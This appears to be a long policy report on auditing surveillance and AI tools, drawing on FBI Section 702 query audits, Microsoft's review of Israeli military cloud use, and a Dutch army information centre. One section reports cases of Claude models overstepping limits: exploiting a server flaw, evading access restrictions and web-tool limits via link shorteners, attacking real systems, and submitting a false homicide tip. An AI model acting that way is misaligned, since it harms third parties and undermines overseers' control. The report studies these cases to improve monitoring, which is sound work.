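The FBI has had many of these problems with a database that is not an AI system. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The collection also includes messages that Americans sent them, and FBI staff can search it for an American's name. A search must aim to find foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts and be narrow enough to return little else.

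The most thorough public account is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). For several years, the Justice Department's auditors found no significant problems. From about 2016 they found more and more improper searches, many run in batches, so one bad decision could affect thousands of people. FBI staff ran searches on people arrested at protests in the summer of 2020, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A ministry should therefore keep auditing the flood tool even if the first few years of audits find no significant problems.

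The auditors work in the department's National Security Division, outside the FBI. They receive logs every week but cannot enter the FBI's systems themselves. A law passed in April 2024 required them to check every search that FBI staff labelled as a search for an American. In the following year they checked 9,089 of these and found that 127 (1.4%) broke the rules. Sixty-eight of the 127 failed the legal standard, 37 of them only because somebody had mistyped a search term. In 18 cases the FBI did not have enough facts to justify the search.

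The auditors also sampled searches that staff had labelled as foreign, because a wrong label avoids the extra checks. A random sample of 498 contained four violations, including two mislabelled searches for Americans. Reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division covered another 10,667 searches and found 64 more with the wrong label. One employee, relying on outdated guidance, accounted for 37 of the 66. In an earlier case, an employee had chosen the wrong label on purpose to see the results without writing a justification.

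The auditors of the flood tool should likewise read some of the searches labelled "people in danger", because a careful wrongdoer would choose that label.

### How the FBI's numbers changed

The number of reported searches for Americans has fallen enormously since 2021. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues that such searches should require a warrant, explains why the figures are hard to compare:

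| Year | Reported number | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | For part of the year, searches covered Section 702 data unless the user opted out |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | Users had to opt in |
| 2023 | 57,094 | The FBI began counting roughly how many Americans it searched for, instead of how many searches it ran |
| 2024 | 5,518 | The new law required approval beforehand, but the FBI left out searches made with one tool |
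| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI switched that tool off early in the year |

The opt-in rule probably explains most of the first drop. Many employees had been searching Section 702 data without meaning to, and that stopped when the default changed. The change in counting then lowered the next figure, regardless of any change in how staff searched. Searches rose 35% in 2025, according to an FBI letter to Congress cited in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), so the long decline has at least paused. None of these totals matches the auditors' 9,089, partly because the official count removes repeated searches and covers different months.

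The share of searches that fail the legal standard is better evidence of reform, because it does not automatically fall when people search less. Among the searches auditors reviewed, that share fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and to under 1% in the year after the new law. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General credited several changes, including the opt-in rule, written justifications and approval by a lawyer. It did not try to measure the effect of each change separately, because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years.

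Batch searches are the clearest case, with tens of thousands of violations from 2019 to 2021. After September 2023, when every batch needed a lawyer's approval, the auditors found only two batch searches that failed the legal standard. Staff were also running far fewer batches, so the approval rule may have worked partly by discouraging staff from requesting them.

These results have a large gap. In August 2024 the National Security Division discovered that FBI staff could use a filter to pick out people who had been in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. The FBI had not treated this as searching, so it kept no count, and its staff probably did not get approval or record their reasons. According to Just Security, the division told the surveillance court that it lacked the historical data to work out whether those searches were lawful.

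A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a compliance rate of 98.9%. That rate covers only searches that the FBI itself identified as searches for Americans and that the division then reviewed, so it cannot include the filter searches. The auditors might have found the filter sooner if they could have entered the system and tried every button, which is why there are 20 test searches on the flood tool.

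Just Security's main objection is that no internal check can replace a judge. One weakness of monitoring is that it usually begins after the search, when the patrol may already have the man's location. For searches that can put someone in prison, the ministry should require independent approval first and use the log to check that staff obtained it.

### AI agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent can leave the permitted scope even when its user stays within it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes several cases on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It also used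 link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

In one test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that they "did not rule out form submissions".

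The website's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The criticism was fair, because detectives could have wasted days on an invented witness, and a grieving family might have heard of a new lead.

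Anthropic's rules for the test resembled a vague scope statement. They listed forbidden actions, and the model found one they had left out. A list of permitted actions would have been safer. It could have allowed the model to read any page but submit forms only on test sites. For the flood engineers' agent, the list could allow it to read villagers' messages and draft orders for boats. Anything else would need a person's approval.

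Most of the cases were examples of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. This leaves a recognisable pattern in a log, in which the system refuses a request and the agent then gets the same thing by another route. For example, the flood agent might be unable to open pictures of a neighbouring district and fetch them from the border unit's shared folder instead. Each step may look harmless, so the monitoring software has to analyse the steps together. As with prompt injection, the log has to include the agent's own steps, or the auditors may blame the engineer for them.

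Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents that summer. Its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises because a configuration error connected them to the internet, while their instructions described a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The misleading instructions explain much of this behaviour, but perhaps not all of it, since Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was real. The company also found that Claude had never tried to hide evidence of its actions and had sometimes tried to stop the task.

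Anthropic has since added a real-time detector. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that it looks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gains internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might still have missed the false tip, because that model was supposed to be on the internet and was filling in an ordinary public form. In October the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". A defence ministry that cannot yet monitor an agent's actions could sensibly do the same.

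### Privacy, secrecy and workload

The log is itself a surveillance record. It shows whom the ministry searched for, perhaps including a missing child, and a commander could use it to see which engineers work slowly. The ministry should restrict the log to checking scope, finding faults and investigating incidents, and should record every time an auditor opens it. It could delete the detailed entries after two years unless investigators need them. It should keep the monthly totals, without names, because auditors need them as a baseline to spot slow growth.

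A foreign intelligence service would also like to read the log, since a list of searches reveals what an army is worried about. Cleared auditors can read the full log on a secret network, as they would examine the model. Section 702 data is among the most sensitive the US government holds, and the FBI still sends its search logs to another part of the Justice Department every week.

The objection about workload has better evidence. Some FBI witnesses complained of "audit fatigue", and colleagues joked about "FISA jail" for people who broke the rules. Approval for politically sensitive searches sometimes took weeks or months. Several officials feared that staff had stopped running searches they should run and might miss a threat. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not investigate why searches had declined, so nobody knows how often staff failed to run searches they should have run.

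Penalties were rarer than the nickname suggests. The FBI found negligence in six of more than 800 cases decided between June 2023 and November 2024. At least one mid-sized field office required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches for foreigners, and its staff said the burden was reasonable. Some liked having a record that would protect them if anyone questioned a search later.

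Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that units in wartime are tempted to skip continuous checks because operations move so quickly. They argue that commanders may then judge an operation by the system's own output instead of by what happened on the ground. If the flood tool marks an empty roof as a successful rescue, for example, a coordinator who looks only at the screen will think the boats are doing well.

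The checks should therefore take as little of the users' time as possible. The software can record the user, data, output and version automatically. Flood engineers could state their purpose once at the start of an emergency, because it is nearly always the same. A search for a particular person would need a typed reason. The FBI used to let staff choose reasons from a menu, but it switched to typed explanations after the surveillance court doubted in 2021 that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts. If a child is in the water, the coordinator should be able to search first and explain the next day. The 2024 law similarly exempts threats to life from its approval rule.

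### A responsible-AI officer in each unit

Some departures from scope are never logged, and the people most likely to notice them are those working where the system is used. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that military units appoint responsible-AI officers, much as they already have people who run safety programmes. Britain has such officers at the level of major defence organisations. In CSET's proposal, the officer would teach colleagues about AI, pass on new information, document system faults and users' mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority. Units would also have to regularly renew their certification to use decision-support systems.

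This is a sensible way to collect reports that would otherwise remain gossip. An officer who works near the border unit might hear months before an outside auditor that an analyst has started using the engineers' tool. But the officer, like other internal staff, cannot replace an independent reviewer.

The FBI's experience suggests that units report few of their own mistakes. In the year the auditors found 127 improper searches for Americans, three field offices reported four more themselves. The comparison is a little unfair, because many violations were typing errors that the user may never have noticed, and staff knew that somebody would read every search anyway. Still, an incident count based only on units' own reports will probably be much too low. If a unit reports nothing for a year, its staff may be careful or they may be afraid to report mistakes, and the auditors should visit to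 find out which.

For the flood tool, the officer could record on a one-page form what happened, which version was running, who could be harmed, and when somebody first noticed. The form would go to the commander and the audit office at the same time, so that neither could suppress it. Honest mistakes would lead to retraining, while hiding one would lead to disciplinary action. If the incident affected anyone outside the army, the ministry would have 72 hours from discovery to tell them, unless the auditors agreed that a warning would endanger someone. The form should give the date of the incident as well as the date of discovery, because a ministry could meet the 72-hour limit every time and still take 81 days to discover an incident.

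## Investigating reported misuse: Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry

Reports of misuse sometimes come from an employee's leak or a newspaper story instead of an official form, and someone then has to find out whether they are true. Microsoft faced this in 2025, after reports that Israel's military was relying on its technology in the war in Gaza. It reviewed this customer twice that year and found a problem only the second time.

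### The review that found nothing

After the early press reports and complaints from staff, Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to investigate further. Together they interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its AI tools or Azure, its cloud service, to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

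Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers and devices, or what happens in the ministry's government cloud, which runs under contracts with other providers. Neither gap explains what the review missed, because the recordings at the centre of the later story were reportedly on Microsoft's own servers.

Microsoft also said that armed forces typically use their own or a defence supplier's surveillance software. That may be true, but an army can run its own surveillance software and still rent storage from Microsoft.

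### The story about stored phone calls

On August 6, The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, an investigation with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, described a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls. Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had kept it in a separate area of Azure since 2022. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft files and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. According to the files, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the data may have belonged to other units.

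Officers previously had to choose a target before they could record that person's calls. With the archive, they could go back, usually about a month, and listen to the calls of anyone who had since become of interest. Three sources from the unit said the system had helped to prepare airstrikes. One said that when officers wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, they looked in the archive for an excuse. Several insisted that it had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis. The leaked files are good evidence that the military stored a great deal of data, but the claims about how officers used it rest on unnamed sources.

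How much Microsoft knew is disputed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, in late 2021. Microsoft says Nadella attended for only ten minutes and that nobody discussed the content of the data. Internal records seen by the Guardian describe Nadella suggesting that the unit start with certain workloads and gradually move towards 70% of its data. Sariel does not appear to have mentioned phone calls, but documents suggest that Microsoft engineers understood the data would include audio files.

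The Israeli military said that its work with such companies was based on "legally supervised agreements" and that it followed international law. After publication it added that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's announcement seven weeks later.

### What the second review opened and what it left closed

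On August 15 Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which directed an outside technical consultancy. They examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. Neither they nor Microsoft opened anything the Israeli ministry had stored. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, an email to staff from the company's president, Brad Smith, explained that Microsoft protects its customers' privacy and does not access their content in this type of investigation.

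On September 25 Smith announced that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's story, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Storage records can show how much data a customer keeps and where, but not whether a file is a recorded phone call. An engineer's email about audio files could show that, but Microsoft has not published any such email.

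Press accounts were more definite. The Associated Press's *Microsoft cuts Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had found the products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Davies and Abraham's *Israel/OPT* (2025) reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms, so Microsoft may well have been blunter in private than in public.

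The second review most likely succeeded because the Guardian had named a unit, a product, a country and a type of data, so the lawyers knew which invoices and messages to look for. The first review had looked for signs that Microsoft's technology had harmed people, which invoices can hardly show. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not access.

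Another possible reason is that some employees could not speak freely. Microsoft later decided to re-examine how it manages staff who hold security clearances in some countries outside the United States. It has not said why, but an employee with an Israeli clearance might be legally barred from telling an American lawyer what a customer stores. Reviewers should therefore ask each interviewee whether a clearance prevents them from answering, and report how many said yes.

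Microsoft had good reasons not to open the files. Hospitals and banks use Azure too, and would not want a supplier that reads its customers' data whenever a newspaper makes an allegation. Opening the recordings would also have let more strangers listen to Palestinians' private calls. But a supplier that never looks at its customers' data may depend on leaks to learn what it is storing.

As a compromise, a contract could let a security-cleared outsider acceptable to both sides check a small sample of files, or just the file types, after a serious allegation. The supplier could suspend the service if the customer refused. Microsoft did part of this when it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. It has not published the ministry's answer.

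### What Microsoft cut off

The inquiry ended on June 4, 2026 with Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the September findings unchanged. The public record now looks like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Cut off | Specified subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services |
| Continued | Cybersecurity work for Israel; software, professional services and other Azure cloud and AI services for the ministry, including translation |
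| Not public | Covington's full report and suggestions, the exact services disabled, the underlying evidence, and which of the Guardian's claims it supports |

It is also unclear what happened to the recordings. Microsoft cites press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. The surveillance may therefore have continued without Microsoft after the suspension.

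Microsoft announced five changes. It will improve its checks before signing national security contracts and re-examine its oversight of staff with foreign clearances. It will periodically review its policies and how it applies them, for example when the scope of a project changes. Staff will get clearer guidance, and they can already report concerns through a new channel, anonymously if they wish.

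Some of these changes might have exposed the archive early. In a stricter contract review in 2021, Microsoft could have asked what Sariel meant by "sensitive workloads", and an engineer could have used the anonymous channel in 2022. But the company has set few deadlines and has not announced any outside check on whether the changes work. It plans to report its own progress in its annual human rights report.

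### Critics inside and outside the company

The day after the suspension, six human rights groups wrote to Microsoft. They called the suspension a positive step but asked the company to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and, where it found that a service contributed to abuses, to suspend the service and end the relationship. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) argues that years of public reporting had given Microsoft ample reason to look harder, and that the company had not disclosed whether it had done so. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, including some for security and military purposes.

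An employee interrupted a speech by Nadella in May, and protesters occupied Smith's office in late August. In December, according to The National, shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well the company's human rights checks worked.

Smith responded to such pressure by saying that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" but a company that decides which services to offer. He also defended Microsoft's continuing work to protect Israel and other countries in the region from cyberattacks.

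A narrow suspension is reasonable if the remaining services are unrelated to surveillance. Defending a hospital's network from hackers probably is, but translation may not be, since the same service could translate a letter or an intercepted call. Because Microsoft has not said exactly what it disabled, outsiders cannot judge whether it disabled the right services.

### The Dutch army's information centre

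The Dutch army set up its Land Information Manoeuvre Centre in March 2020 to gather information about the pandemic and to experiment with new ways of using information in military operations. The centre produced 87 reports in eight months, at first on hospital capacity and infections, and later on burnt phone masts, food banks and false stories about Bill Gates. It used a media-monitoring tool that turned news stories and Facebook comments into word clouds and scores for public mood. At its peak, the mailing list had 94 addresses, many of them outside the defence ministry.

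*Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis sought"), a later report by an outside commission, the Onderzoekscommissie LIMC, concluded that the centre's activities had no legal basis and would have been unlawful even if the centre had never handled personal data. Under Dutch law, the army may help civil authorities only at their request and with the government's approval. The army spent months trying to obtain a suitable request while the centre kept operating.

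This was unauthorised scope expansion. The Israeli case differs because Unit 8200's own commander promoted the archive, and Microsoft enforced its own terms of service.

The known harm in the Dutch case was also far smaller. The reports named 50 people, including ministers, researchers and participants in public debate, a total of 104 times. The commission found no sign that staff had searched for particular individuals or kept profiles of them, and it thought the early work on hospitals had been useful.

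The commission was not fully independent. The defence ministry paid its costs, and the minister chose its chair, Harm Brouwer, a former head of the Dutch intelligence oversight body. Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2022) records that Brouwer picked the other members. But the commission had powers that Covington lacked. It could read any ministry document, whatever its classification, and officials had to cooperate.

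The commission used those powers well. It started with the ministry's own timeline of 552 entries, noticed that the army's part contained few emails and asked for all of them. The emails did not change the main story, but the commission learned more from them about how the army had treated its lawyers' advice. It also interviewed about 40 people, asked them for documents and let them comment on the record of their interviews.

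### How early somebody could have stopped it

In both cases, people inside the organisation had important information long before the public did.

| Date | What people inside knew | Time until the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | | |
| Late 2021 | Unit 8200 wanted to move large amounts of secret data to Azure | Almost four years |
| Early 2022 | Engineers were working with the unit daily, and apparently understood that the data included audio | About three and a half years |
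| May 2025 | The first review had interviewed dozens of employees | Four months |
| August 6, 2025 | The Guardian had published its story | 50 days |
| **Dutch army** | | |
| February 2020 | A lawyer had advised that such work needed the minister's approval | Nine months |
| March 2020 | The ministry's legal director had raised the matter with the army's commander | Eight months |
| July 2020 | Ministry officials had discovered that the centre was already sending out reports | Over four months |
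| August 26, 2020 | Senior officials had met to discuss the problem | Three months |
| November 15, 2020 | The newspaper NRC had published its story | 12 days |

In 2021, "sensitive workloads" could have meant many things, and it is easy to judge that period too harshly in hindsight. By early 2022, however, asking the engineers a single question might have been enough to find out which. The commission on the Dutch centre sympathised with its improvised start during an emergency, but concluded that the army should have halted the work in May or June 2020.

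The Dutch warnings failed partly because critics and supporters had different information. Lawyers who had objected were not on the mailing list, so some officials were still discussing whether the centre could begin work it was already doing. In August officials drafted a warning to the minister, but the legal director held it back because it did not yet offer a solution. An independent reviewer with the right to take unsolved problems directly to the minister can avoid this.

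### From an allegation to a remedy

Suppose an engineer tells a newspaper that the border unit is using the flood tool to look for a man. The national auditors can learn from both cases.

The auditors should begin by preserving records. In the Dutch case, nobody secured data from the monitoring tool for forensic examination, so investigators could no longer establish how much personal information it had processed. Microsoft had its business records, but does not seem to have said when it secured them. The flood tool deletes its pictures after 30 days, so the auditors should have the deletion stopped the day they hear the allegation. They should also copy the access logs before the border unit learns what they are looking for.

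The auditors then need to decide what question to investigate. In its first review, Microsoft asked a question that it was unlikely to be able to answer from its records. After the NRC story, the Dutch ministry's data protection officer opened an inquiry, which Ministerie van Defensie (2021) describes as an examination of compliance with privacy law. The inquiry correctly found that the centre had no legal basis for processing personal data. The later commission, which had a broader task, found that the centre had no legal basis for its work at all. For the flood tool, the auditors could ask, "Who has used it to look for a particular person since January, and who approved that?" This question is narrow enough to answer from the logs, and it also covers the officials who gave permission.

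The engineer also needs protection. The Guardian kept its sources anonymous, and Microsoft added its anonymous channel only after the scandal. In the Dutch army, some of the lawyers who objected were young, and they felt ignored or even excluded. Onderzoekscommissie LIMC praised their courage, but only two years later. The auditors can request the logs of every unit, so that their request does not reveal whom the engineer accused. They should also avoid quoting details that only one person could have known.

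A decision on suspension should not wait for the final report. Microsoft disabled services during its review, though by then the customer had had 50 days, which was plenty of time to move data. The Dutch meeting in August produced no formal minutes, and participants left with different ideas of what they had agreed, from closing the centre to shortening its mailing list. The next day the army stopped nearly all external distribution but let the work continue. For the flood tool, the minister already has a 72-hour deadline to decide on the border accounts. The minister should also order the border unit not to destroy any pictures it has already exported or move them to another system.

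The Dutch did best on publication. Their public report includes the commission's methods, two specialist studies and all 13 corrections that the minister requested. But it appeared in January 2023, almost 26 months after the newspaper story. Microsoft announced its main finding within 50 days and then published only a summary. The auditors could combine the two approaches by publishing a short statement of established facts after a few weeks and a full report later. Until then, the ministry should be careful about what it tells the public. The day after the NRC story, the Dutch ministry said in a press release that the centre kept to the law. Internal emails show that senior officials already knew the centre had worked without a legal basis.

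Finally, someone has to check whether the remedy worked. In Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2023), the Dutch minister accepted all the commission's conclusions and described new legal staff, a training programme and a study of whether soldiers could practise on invented data. The army had already abolished the centre in March 2022, but it turned the remaining staff into a team preparing a similar one. That could be proper if the new centre has a legal basis. Neither the Dutch ministry nor Microsoft appears to have appointed an outsider to return and check its changes.

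The flood tool's auditors should go back after three months. They could ask a volunteer in a red coat to stand in view of a drone, then try to find that person using a border unit's account. They should also check whether the border unit has bought a different tool that does the same thing.
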